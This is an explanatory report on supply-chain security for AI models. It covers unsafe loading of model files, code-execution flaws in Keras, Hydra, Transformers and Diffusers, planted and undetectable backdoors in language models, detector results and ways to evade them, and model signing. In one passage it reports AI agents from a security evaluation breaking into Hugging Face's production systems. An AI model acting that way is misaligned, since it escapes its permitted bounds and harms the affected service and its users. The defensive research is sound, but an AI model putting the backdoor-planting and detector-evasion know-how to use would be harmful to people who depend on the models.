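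Loading a GGUF file should therefore not run anything from the file, apart from the template discussed below. The main danger in the rest of the file is a memory error. Many model readers are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved. If a reader uses a size given in the file without checking it, an attacker can enter a false size that makes the reader do this. Reading too far may crash the program or leak data, and writing too far can let the attacker run code. CVE-2024-21802, a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, allowed such writes. A reader can prevent these errors by checking every size before using it, as the safetensors reader does.

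Even a safetensors file can cause such a memory error if a program opens it without the official library. That library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and Dahlgren and colleagues gave it their highest rating for memory safety. An individual researcher's report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes an independent C++ reader that can read past the end of its memory when it opens a malformed safetensors file. The reader includes a function that catches the problem, but a program has to call it separately. The researcher acknowledges that the flaw does not by itself let anyone run code.

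Auditors now treat this as a standard risk for models on phones and other small devices. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for such devices, on behalf of OSTIF, a fund that arranges security reviews of open-source software. The review focused on how ExecuTorch reads its model files and on memory safety in its C++ code.

### ONNX and SavedModel, which store the calculation

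ONNX is a format for moving models between machine-learning libraries. An ONNX file stores the weights and a graph, which lists the operations and the order in which to apply them. The program that runs the model supplies the code for each operation. Most operations are ordinary mathematics, such as multiplying two arrays. A model can also refer to custom operations, but these work only if the user has separately installed the code for them, so a supplier of such a model is also shipping ordinary software.

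Large ONNX models often keep their weights in separate files, whose locations are listed in the main file. The vulnerability CVE-2024-27318 allowed a model to list a location outside its own folder, so a program loading the model could read an unrelated private file as if it were weights. The ONNX project had tried to fix the same problem once before, and it corrected the check on file locations in version 1.16.0. An attacker could not run code this way, but could perhaps learn a file's contents.

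SavedModel is the equivalent format in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. TensorFlow's *save model* explains that a SavedModel stores each layer's configuration and its functions, recorded as graphs of operations. Some TensorFlow operations read and write files, so a graph can access files without exploiting any flaw. A SavedModel is in effect a program in a limited language, and TensorFlow's developers advise users to treat it as one.

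Kellas and colleagues note that both formats permit operations that attackers could abuse in certain settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack. Pickle may be easier for attackers to exploit. If developers abandon it, more attackers may turn to formats like these.

### Keras and the repeated failures of its safe mode

Keras is a library for building neural networks, and it can use TensorFlow or PyTorch to do the calculations. According to TensorFlow's *Save, serialize, and export models*, a `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that contains the weights, a metadata file and a configuration file named `config.json`, which describes the model layer by layer. To rebuild the model, Keras finds the class listed for each layer and creates an object of that class with the listed settings.

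A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which can store the developer's own Python code. Keras therefore has a safe mode, which is on by default when a program loads a model and is meant to refuse stored code. Researchers have found at least six ways around it since the start of 2025.

NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that made Keras call any Python function named in a model's configuration, with the arguments given there, even in safe mode. The flaw did not involve Lambda layers. The Keras team's advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), lists 3.9 as the first fixed version.

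The fix for CVE-2025-1550 was incomplete. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* describes how an attacker could misuse Keras's own functions to overwrite files on the user's computer, which in many cases lets the attacker run code. PickleBall's allowlists may have the same weakness.

Two further Keras flaws appeared in September 2025 in records from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. One let a model's configuration turn safe mode off before Keras reached a Lambda layer in the same file (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-9906*, 2025). The other was that Keras did not apply safe mode to `.h5` files, an older format that the library still reads (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-9905*, 2025). Checkmarx had already shown that a hostile `.h5` file made with TensorFlow 2.15 still ran its code in version 2.18. The developers had stopped such code from being written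 into new files, but it could still run from old ones.

The problems continued in 2026. OSV's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability* describes a layer type that could load an external SavedModel even in Keras's safe mode. An attacker's code would then run later, when somebody used the model. Version 3.13.2 fixed this. Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* describes a flaw in version 3.14.0, where some functions treated safe mode as turned off if nobody had set it.

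Throughout this period, a supplier could have truthfully stated that its product used Keras models with safe mode on. The statement would have meant little without the Keras version, and even the latest version sometimes had an unreported flaw.

### Configuration files that name what to create

Other libraries have made the same mistake as Keras with weights stored in safetensors. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in three of them. All three used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that many AI projects use to manage complicated settings.

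A Hydra configuration can name a class and give the arguments for creating an object of that class, which Hydra's `instantiate` function then creates. The developers of the three libraries used `instantiate` to create parts of their own models, and seem to have overlooked that it accepts any Python function as well as any class. An attacker who could edit the configuration could therefore choose which function the program called. This is much like pickle's REDUCE instruction, except that the function's name is in a readable text file.

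| Library | Maker | Where the configuration was | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | In the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | In `config.json`, next to a safetensors file | July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | In `config.json`, or in the metadata of the safetensors file itself | June 2025 |

FlexTok's weights were in safetensors, and the safetensors reader worked correctly, returning the `__metadata__` section as plain text. FlexTok then converted that text into settings and passed them to Hydra. A scanner that checked only whether the file was valid safetensors would have found nothing wrong.

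All three teams fixed their libraries with allowlists. NVIDIA's NeMo checks both the name in the configuration and the object it resolves to, because an approved library may import a dangerous module, which a name can then reach through that library. Hydra's developers instead wrote a denylist of dangerous functions, which Unit 42 considers trivial to evade and Hydra's own documentation describes as incomplete.

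As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. It counted more than 700 models on Hugging Face in NeMo's format. It also found that Hugging Face models use more than a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Some of those 50 may not be vulnerable, because Hydra is safe when the configuration comes from the developer rather than from a downloaded file. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in stressing the danger because it sells a product that detects these attacks, but the makers' fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

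### Scripts and the `trust_remote_code` setting

Some models come with a Python script, as `tern-7b` does with `modeling_tern.py`. The simplest attack is to put hostile code in such a script and persuade people to run it. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a case from May 2026, in which a Hugging Face repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository posed as a new OpenAI model, became the most popular new repository on the site and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The format of the weights made no difference, because the attack ran from a script. Users had to start the script themselves, so the number of victims must be smaller than the number of downloads, but nobody has published a figure.

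Pluto Security also found a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that bypassed `trust_remote_code`, the setting that normally stops Transformers from running such scripts. Transformers copied every entry in a downloaded `config.json` into its own settings, including one meant only for internal use. That entry could name a repository of kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors. Transformers then downloaded the kernels and ran the Python code that came with them, even with `trust_remote_code` off. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Hugging Face's fix blocks such configuration values and requires the user's explicit consent before loading kernels from outside sources.

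Pluto Security lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 (released on 29 August 2025) up to but not including 5.3.0 (released on 4 March 2026). It counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period. But the flaw also required an optional package, `kernels`, which was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same months. The smaller number better indicates how many installations were exposed, though neither is a count of computers, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

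An accurate SBOM would have helped here only once the flaw was publicly recorded. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) appeared on 24 May, more than eleven weeks after the repaired version, and until then a firm that searched its SBOMs for known flaws would have missed this one. Nearly three months after the repair, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says that versions before 4.56.0 lack the faulty code. A firm that relied on the record alone would have had to investigate many older copies unnecessarily.

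Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports on three flaws that the security company Zafran published on 27 July 2026. In all three, Diffusers checked for scripts at one moment and loaded them at another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the check was part of the download step. When a user loaded a model from a folder already on the computer, Diffusers skipped both the download and the check, then ran any scripts in the folder.

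In another of the three, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an attacker could change the files between the check and loading. Zafran measured this gap at about 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could still have caught some of its users by changing the files briefly. A developer who specified a fixed commit should have been safe from this version of the attack, because both requests would then return the same files. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Hugging Face has acknowledged a similar flaw in Transformers, which Zafran also reported.

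### Chat templates and tokenizers

Most chat templates are written in Jinja, a language web developers use to generate pages. A Jinja template can reach Python's own functions and run commands on the computer unless the software restricts it.

llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python programs, did not restrict it. It took the template from the GGUF file and ran it with full access, so a hostile template could take over the computer when the program prepared a conversation. This flaw, CVE-2024-34359, became public in May 2024. Version 0.2.72 runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from dangerous functions. The weights in such a file could be perfectly ordinary, and someone who checked only those would have missed the attack.

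Tokenizer files can also be used to run code, though they look even less like programs because they are mostly lists of pieces of text and their numbers. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer ran code in May 2026 by making small changes to a model's `tokenizer.json`. In the same month, HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications that an administrator might not think of as software that loads models. Without logging in, attackers could make a ChromaDB server load a model configuration from Hugging Face and run code from it.

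### What each format leaves open

The table covers how the formats were designed to work and the flaws described above. "By design" means that an attacker does not need to exploit a bug.

| Format | What it can hold besides arrays | Can loading or using it run an attacker's code? | What a user must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including most PyTorch files | Calls to almost any Python function | By design, unless a restricted loader blocks it | Whether the restricted loader is on, and the PyTorch version |
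| Safetensors | Short pieces of text | Only through a flaw in the reader or in a program that interprets the text | Which software reads the file, and what other files it loads |
| GGUF | Settings, a tokenizer and a chat template | Only through a flaw, such as a memory error or an unrestricted template | The reader's version, and whether it sandboxes templates |
| ONNX | A graph of operations, locations of other files | Only through a flaw or through custom operations that the user has installed | Which custom operations the model needs, and the version of the software |
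| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, some of which can access files | By design, within the limits of those operations | Who made the model, and whether it runs in isolation |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Names of classes to create, stored Python code | By design with safe mode off, and through flaws with it on | The Keras version, and whether safe mode is on |
| Keras (`.h5`) | The same, in an older layout | By design, and safe mode had no effect before the 2025 repair | The Keras version, and who made the file |

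Knowing the file format answers only part of the question in the last column. For example, a supplier that ships `tern-7b` can correctly declare that the weights are in safetensors, but the model will not load without `modeling_tern.py`, so the product has to run that script too. One supplier might read the script and ship a fixed copy. Another might let the product download the newest version from Hugging Face each time it starts, so anyone who gained control of the repository could run code on every customer's computer. Both would declare the same format, so a customer could tell the two products apart only by knowing whether each one fixes the script's revision. The customer would also need to know about optional packages such as `kernels`, because CVE-2026-4372 affected only products that included `kernels`.

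## How do model weights differ from compiled software?

Loading a safetensors file correctly only puts numbers into memory, but those numbers determine how the model behaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file from a backdoor in the weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour the model has learned, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Malware scanners can help with infected files, but backdoored weights contain no malicious code for them to find.

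SBOMs were designed for compiled software, which a compiler produces from source code. Such software has separable parts, source code for rebuilding it, a stable identity, a public record of known flaws, and patches. Weights have some of these properties only in part and lack others entirely.

### Parts and source

In the Log4j example, the payroll program contained the flawed library as a separate file with its own name and version. A set of weights has no separately supplied parts. The few hundred arrays in `tern-7b` correspond to steps in the calculation. During training, the software measures the model's errors on a batch of text, slightly adjusts nearly all seven billion numbers to reduce those errors, and repeats this many thousands of times, so every text affects numbers throughout the file. A list of the arrays would therefore not show which datasets the developers used or whether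 an attacker had planted examples in one of them.

The closest equivalent to source code for model weights is the training data, the training program and its settings. A programmer with the same source code and compiler can often rebuild a program exactly, as long as the build leaves out details such as the date. Repeating a training run rarely produces the same file, partly because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, repeated some training runs with different random choices and got different weights each time.

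A developer can repeat the random choices by reusing the seed, the number that determines them, but rounding can still change the result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and may add the pieces in a different order each time. The differences start tiny but can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but a new processor or library version may still change the result.

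Outsiders can seldom try to reproduce a model's training. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. A buyer who doubts a supplier's account of how it made a model has to rely on records or on tests of the finished model.

### One model in many files

At 16 bits per weight, `tern-7b` takes up 14 GB. Many people's computers don't have enough memory for that, so they use a version converted to 4 bits per weight, which takes up 3.5 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The conversion software therefore divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. With a scale of 0.01, the weights 0.021, −0.048, 0.070 and 0.006 become the whole numbers 2, −5, 7 and 1. When the model runs, the software multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.02, −0.05, 0.07 and 0.01. Storing one 16-bit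 scale for every 32 weights would add about 0.4 GB.

Nearly every weight is now slightly wrong, but the model usually behaves almost as before. An attacker, however, can change a model's behaviour a great deal by editing very few weights. Khilar cites an attack, TrojFM, that altered fewer than one in a million weights in the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The backdoor worked between 93.5% and 98.3% of the time.

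Suppose four versions of `tern-7b` are in circulation:

| Version | Size | Weights that differ from the original | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in safetensors | 14 GB | None | Original |
| Copy in pickle format | 14 GB | None | The same |
| 4-bit conversion | About 3.5 GB | Nearly all | Almost the same |
| Copy with a backdoor | 14 GB | Fewer than one in a million | The same until the trigger appears |

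All four have different hashes. A component list could give the same name, version, producer and licence for each of them, and the hashes would not show which change was malicious. Compiled software has a milder form of this problem, since one version of a library comes as different files for Windows and Linux. But the library's publisher usually makes those files and can publish a hash for each, whereas anyone can convert a model and upload the result.

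### Descent instead of inclusion

A program includes its libraries, which remain recognisable inside it. When two models are related, usually one was derived from the other. This is most often done by fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model, called the base, further on new data. The new weights replace the old ones, so the base is no longer present as a component, but the new model keeps most of the base's abilities and possibly its backdoors.

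Merging combines two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.02 in one parent and 0.04 in the other, the merged model has 0.03, and nobody can work out the parents from that number alone. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one. The new model may have a different size and design and need not contain any weights copied from the old one. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record a model's lineage but accept that extensive retraining and merging make lineage hard to document precisely.

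One common technique does resemble inclusion. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 array, the adapter might consist of two arrays of 4,096 by 16, which together hold 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A supplier can ship the adapter separately, in which case the product needs the base to run, or add the adapter's effect to the base weights and ship one file. Under CISA's 2026 definition, the base would count as a dependency of the adapter but not of the combined file, even though the two products would behave almost identically.

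### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The history of a weights file matters much more because inspecting the file doesn't reliably reveal what the model will do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical inspection can reveal this. They give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

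Their construction for arbitrary models adds a hidden check for a digital signature. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the model processes them normally. The company, which holds the secret key, can alter an application so that it passes. However many test applications the bank submits, it has no practical way to find one on which the tampered model differs from the untampered one. This guarantee holds only if the bank can run the model but can't see inside it.

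A stronger result holds even when the bank has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of model: those that use a technique called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The company could therefore disclose its data and code truthfully without revealing the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone checking the training would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the company chose them.

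Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to some networks with many layers. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector that had all the weights. The proof requires a fixed first layer of random numbers and limits on how strongly later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. They also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the company can with it.

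None of these white-box proofs covers the large language models in use today. Khilar argues that the proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly, while an attacker who trains the model on poisoned examples may leave readable traces. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but they do not show how often detectors miss the backdoors that attackers plant in practice.

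### Detectors that examine one model

The largest body of test results comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has other models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

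BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, searches for the backdoor's output instead. It relies on a side effect of training a model to give a fixed reply. Once the model has produced the first word of that reply, it assigns unusually high probability to each word that follows. BAIT tries the tokens (words and word fragments) in the model's vocabulary as possible first words and looks for a run of high-probability words after them. The team tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. It scored 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 means guessing. Five older methods that the team adapted averaged 0.61.

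Four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on language models whose triggers worked at least 95% of the time. The programme's evaluators then tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, where their scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. A less reliable backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly, so the perfect scores are little evidence that the detectors would find backdoors made by an attacker who deliberately accepts some failures.

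*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and tests whether adding one of them to ordinary questions changes the model's internal activity and answers in the way a trigger would.

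The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a hateful sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, all with fixed triggers. They acknowledge that triggers that depend on context, or further training that makes a trigger more specific, could defeat the method.

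BAIT did worse in Microsoft's tests than in its own team's tests. On the three model families for which it finished, it detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for the new scanner. Each family had 6 or 12 backdoored models, and BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models, so the comparison is only approximate. ICLScan, a method from 2025, detected between 0% and 67% of the backdoored models in each family.

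Backdoor triggers that depend on a situation, such as the year being 2028, are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Detectors that need the base model

Two studies from November 2026 compare a suspect fine-tuned model with its base model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) extract the strongest patterns in this difference and translate each into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method put a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one model with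 four billion weights. However, they knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it in the lists without knowing it in advance.

They also tried to evade their own tools. Reordering a network's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Training the model to match its base model whenever the trigger was absent hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. No single method resisted both evasions.

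Khilar's method looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. It scores each token by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it, and compares the score with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When an attacker who knew the scoring rule suppressed the score during training, the method found none of the triggers, though the backdoors still worked every time. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights, and cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at seven billion.

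Both methods require the auditor to have the right base model, so a supplier that discloses lineage gives its customers a better chance of finding a backdoor. A product name and a hash of the final weights would not be enough to identify the base model.

### Known flaws and patches

The flaws with CVE numbers described earlier, such as CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, were all in software that reads or runs models, so a security team can look up the affected versions. A public notice could also name a backdoored model and give its hash, but a search for that hash would find only exact copies, not the 4-bit conversion or fine-tuned models that might have inherited the backdoor.

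Removing a backdoor is harder than replacing a library. Apache's programmers could change the part of Log4j that performed the lookup, but nobody can be sure which weights produce a backdoor. Khilar restored every weight that the detection method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The backdoor therefore depended at least partly on weights other than the ones that had revealed the trigger.

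More training can weaken a backdoor. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers in text models and used them to reduce the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. But Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. Retraining also changes weights throughout the model, unlike a small software patch, so the supplier has to test the whole model again.

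### Software or data?

In August 2023, CISA argued in Lai and Spring's *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that SBOMs should include AI models and their data because AI is a type of software. Lai and Spring also want AI developers to use the numbered vulnerability records that other software has. Their reasons are largely practical: attackers already know how to exploit ordinary flaws in the software around a model, and AI developers have often neglected established security practices. They accept that managing data differs from managing code, and that some problems, such as inputs designed to make a model misclassify an image, need additional methods.

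In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues argue that existing SBOMs cannot handle AI as just another category of software. They propose a record that treats weights as a kind of data, attaches SBOMs to the training and running code, and uses signed records to link the weights to that code, the datasets and the configuration. This reflects how developers produce weights more accurately than a list of included parts does. But they overstate the benefit when they describe hashes as a way to detect poisoned data. A hash can reveal that someone changed a dataset after its owner signed it, but not that the dataset was already poisoned. They do caution that "trusted" in their scheme does not mean secure.

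Both sides want suppliers to record models and datasets, so they disagree less than it first appears. Friedman and Leiserson accept CISA's premise but still propose extra fields for models, to accompany a full SBOM of the surrounding software. Whether weights are called software matters mainly when a rule depends on it, as with the exemption for "non-code files" in CISA's 2026 elements. Whether they count as software under EU law is a separate question.

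### Searching an inventory for a bad model

An SBOM is as useful for the libraries in the loading code as it is for other software libraries. It can also record a model's licence and a hash of the weights, which lets a customer check that the weights delivered are the ones listed. It is less useful for finding a compromised model.

Suppose researchers announce that `tern-7b` has a backdoor and publish the trigger. The firm with 300 applications searches its SBOMs for the file's hash and finds four applications that use the original. The search misses three that use 4-bit conversions and five that use fine-tuned models with new names. A name search might find the conversions, but Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names are not unique, so it could also return unrelated models. The firm will find the fine-tuned models only if their suppliers recorded the lineage.

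For each of the 12 applications, the firm then needs to know whether the backdoor still works. It would make little sense for a vendor to say its product doesn't run the flawed part, because a model has no separate part to leave unused. The firm can test the backdoor by typing in the trigger, and should also try variations, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an incomplete trigger often activates a backdoor too. If the backdoor works, the firm cannot upgrade to a version with only that flaw removed, as it could with Log4j. It has to switch to another model or accept a retrained one that may retain traces of the backdoor. Either way, it has to test the application again.

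## What can hashes, signatures and provenance records prove about a model?

The firm searching for `tern-7b` had to trust its suppliers' account of which model each product contained. Hashes, signatures and provenance records let a customer check part of that account. How much they help depends on where an attacker alters the model, which can happen at any point from the training run to the user's machine.

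### Where someone can alter a model

The first opportunity to tamper with a model is during the training run. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, an intermediate copy of the weights, so that a crash doesn't waste all the work so far. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a threat survey by an industry coalition on AI security, describes how an insider could alter the newest checkpoint and force a restart, so that training continues from the altered copy. An insider could also change the mix of training data, for example by raising the share of text from internet forums from 5% to 20%. The ByteDance intern whose attack PyTorch cited when it changed its default loader was also an insider.

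After training, the weights sit in storage while other teams fine-tune and package them, and anyone with write access to that storage can replace the weights. CoSAI warns companies against assuming that models they develop and store themselves are safe, because staff with privileged access could alter the weights and leave few traces.

Whoever controls a publisher's account on a model hub can replace the publisher's model files. An attacker may not have to steal an account to do this. In one demonstration, a researcher registered a Hugging Face organisation under a real company's name. Employees took it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and overwrite.

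Account names can also change hands. Software often requests a model by the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the account name and put a different model there. Unit 42 found that this problem affected Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and thousands of open-source projects. According to SC Media, Unit 42's researchers re-registered some abandoned names to show that an attacker could use them to deliver a reverse shell. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. A developer who specifies a commit should get an error instead of the attacker's model, because the new repository would not contain that commit.

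An attacker can impersonate a publisher by using a similar name, without taking over an abandoned account. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a model's weights, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name `EleuterAI`, without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done.

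The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark of how models handle hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, and Huynh and Hardouin concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such edits. Their evidence is thin, because a changed fact about the moon would barely affect a ToxiGen score. They also worked for a company that was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. The problem is real, though, because a benchmark can only reveal a false answer to a question it includes.

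The `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` attack of May 2026 also relied on impersonation. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer also cautioned that someone may have inflated the count of 244,000 downloads. Likes and downloads are therefore poor evidence that a model comes from the organisation it names.

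Someone could also alter a model while converting it to another format, and users can't check the converted file against the original's hash. A mirror, a second site that hosts copies of the files, could serve altered ones too.

An attacker who broke into the hub itself could alter many models at once. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that had started inside an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It made a stronger claim about its own published software packages, which it had "verified clean". It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but gave no method for checking model files. Users who had recorded a model's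 hashes before the intrusion could compare them with the hashes of a fresh download, and could also verify the signature if the model's maker had signed it.

### What a hash proves

If the hash of a download matches the published one, the user has the same file the makers hashed. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one.

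Checking a file against a published hash is only as reliable as the source of that hash. If the hash was on the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A hash also doesn't show who made a file or whether it is harmless, since someone who publishes a malicious pickle file can publish a correct hash for it.

### What a signature adds

A signature connects the hash to the holder of a key. The user then needs only the publisher's public key from a trustworthy source, instead of a new hash for every file. Attackers who control a hub can replace the model, the hash and the signature, but they cannot make a valid signature without the publisher's secret key.

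The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Google (2023) argued that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. This holds if the user checks for EleutherAI's signature specifically. But Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their model as `EleuterAI`, and a user who looked only for a "signed" badge would have been no safer. Tracing the attacker helps only after the attack, and only if the signing identity can be linked to a real person.

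### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it covers a whole model of any format or size. Suppose the makers of `tern-7b` use it for a release.

The signing tool first computes a separate hash for every file in the folder, including the configuration, the chat template and the script. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), CoSAI's guidance on using the format, explains that a computer can calculate these hashes in parallel and that a user who needs only the safetensors copy can skip the pickle copy. For extremely large files, the tool can hash portions separately.

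The tool then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which for `tern-7b` might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
chat_template.jinja    b7a0...
config.json            5d1e...
model.safetensors      91c4...
modeling_tern.py       e83f...
pytorch_model.bin      2a6b...
tokenizer.json         07d9...
```

The makers sign this list instead of each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that with separate signatures, somebody could combine files that the makers never meant to go together, such as new weights and an old configuration, and every file would still have a valid signature.

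The signature and the manifest go into a small separate file, `model.sig`, and the model's files stay unchanged. The makers can sign with a key or certificate they already have, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, they log in through an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and receive a certificate that connects a signing key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The makers therefore have no long-term key for an attacker to steal.

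Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. A rogue insider could still release a model under the company's signature, though Sigstore says the log prevents this. The insider would leave a public entry, which helps only if someone at the company watches the log. Makers who sign with their own keys don't get this protection, because only the Sigstore method includes the log.

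To verify the model, a user runs a command such as:

```
model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig \
    --identity release@tern.example \
    --identity_provider PROVIDER \
    tern-7b
```

The tool checks that the signature matches the manifest, that the certificate belongs to the stated identity and that the log contains the signature. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, verification succeeded at first but failed after the user deleted `config.json`, although the weights had not changed.

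CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. If there is a long gap between verifying and loading, an attacker could change the files after the check, as in the Diffusers flaw described earlier. A valid signature does not make a pickle file safer to open. CoSAI suggests that organisations with a rule against pickle enforce it separately when they verify a model.

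### A swapped file and a poisoned one

Suppose a mirror replaces `model.safetensors` with the backdoored copy described earlier, under the same file name. The new file's hash doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker edits the manifest to include the new hash, the makers' signature no longer matches it. The attacker could sign the edited manifest with another account, but verification would still fail because the user requires a signature from `release@tern.example`.

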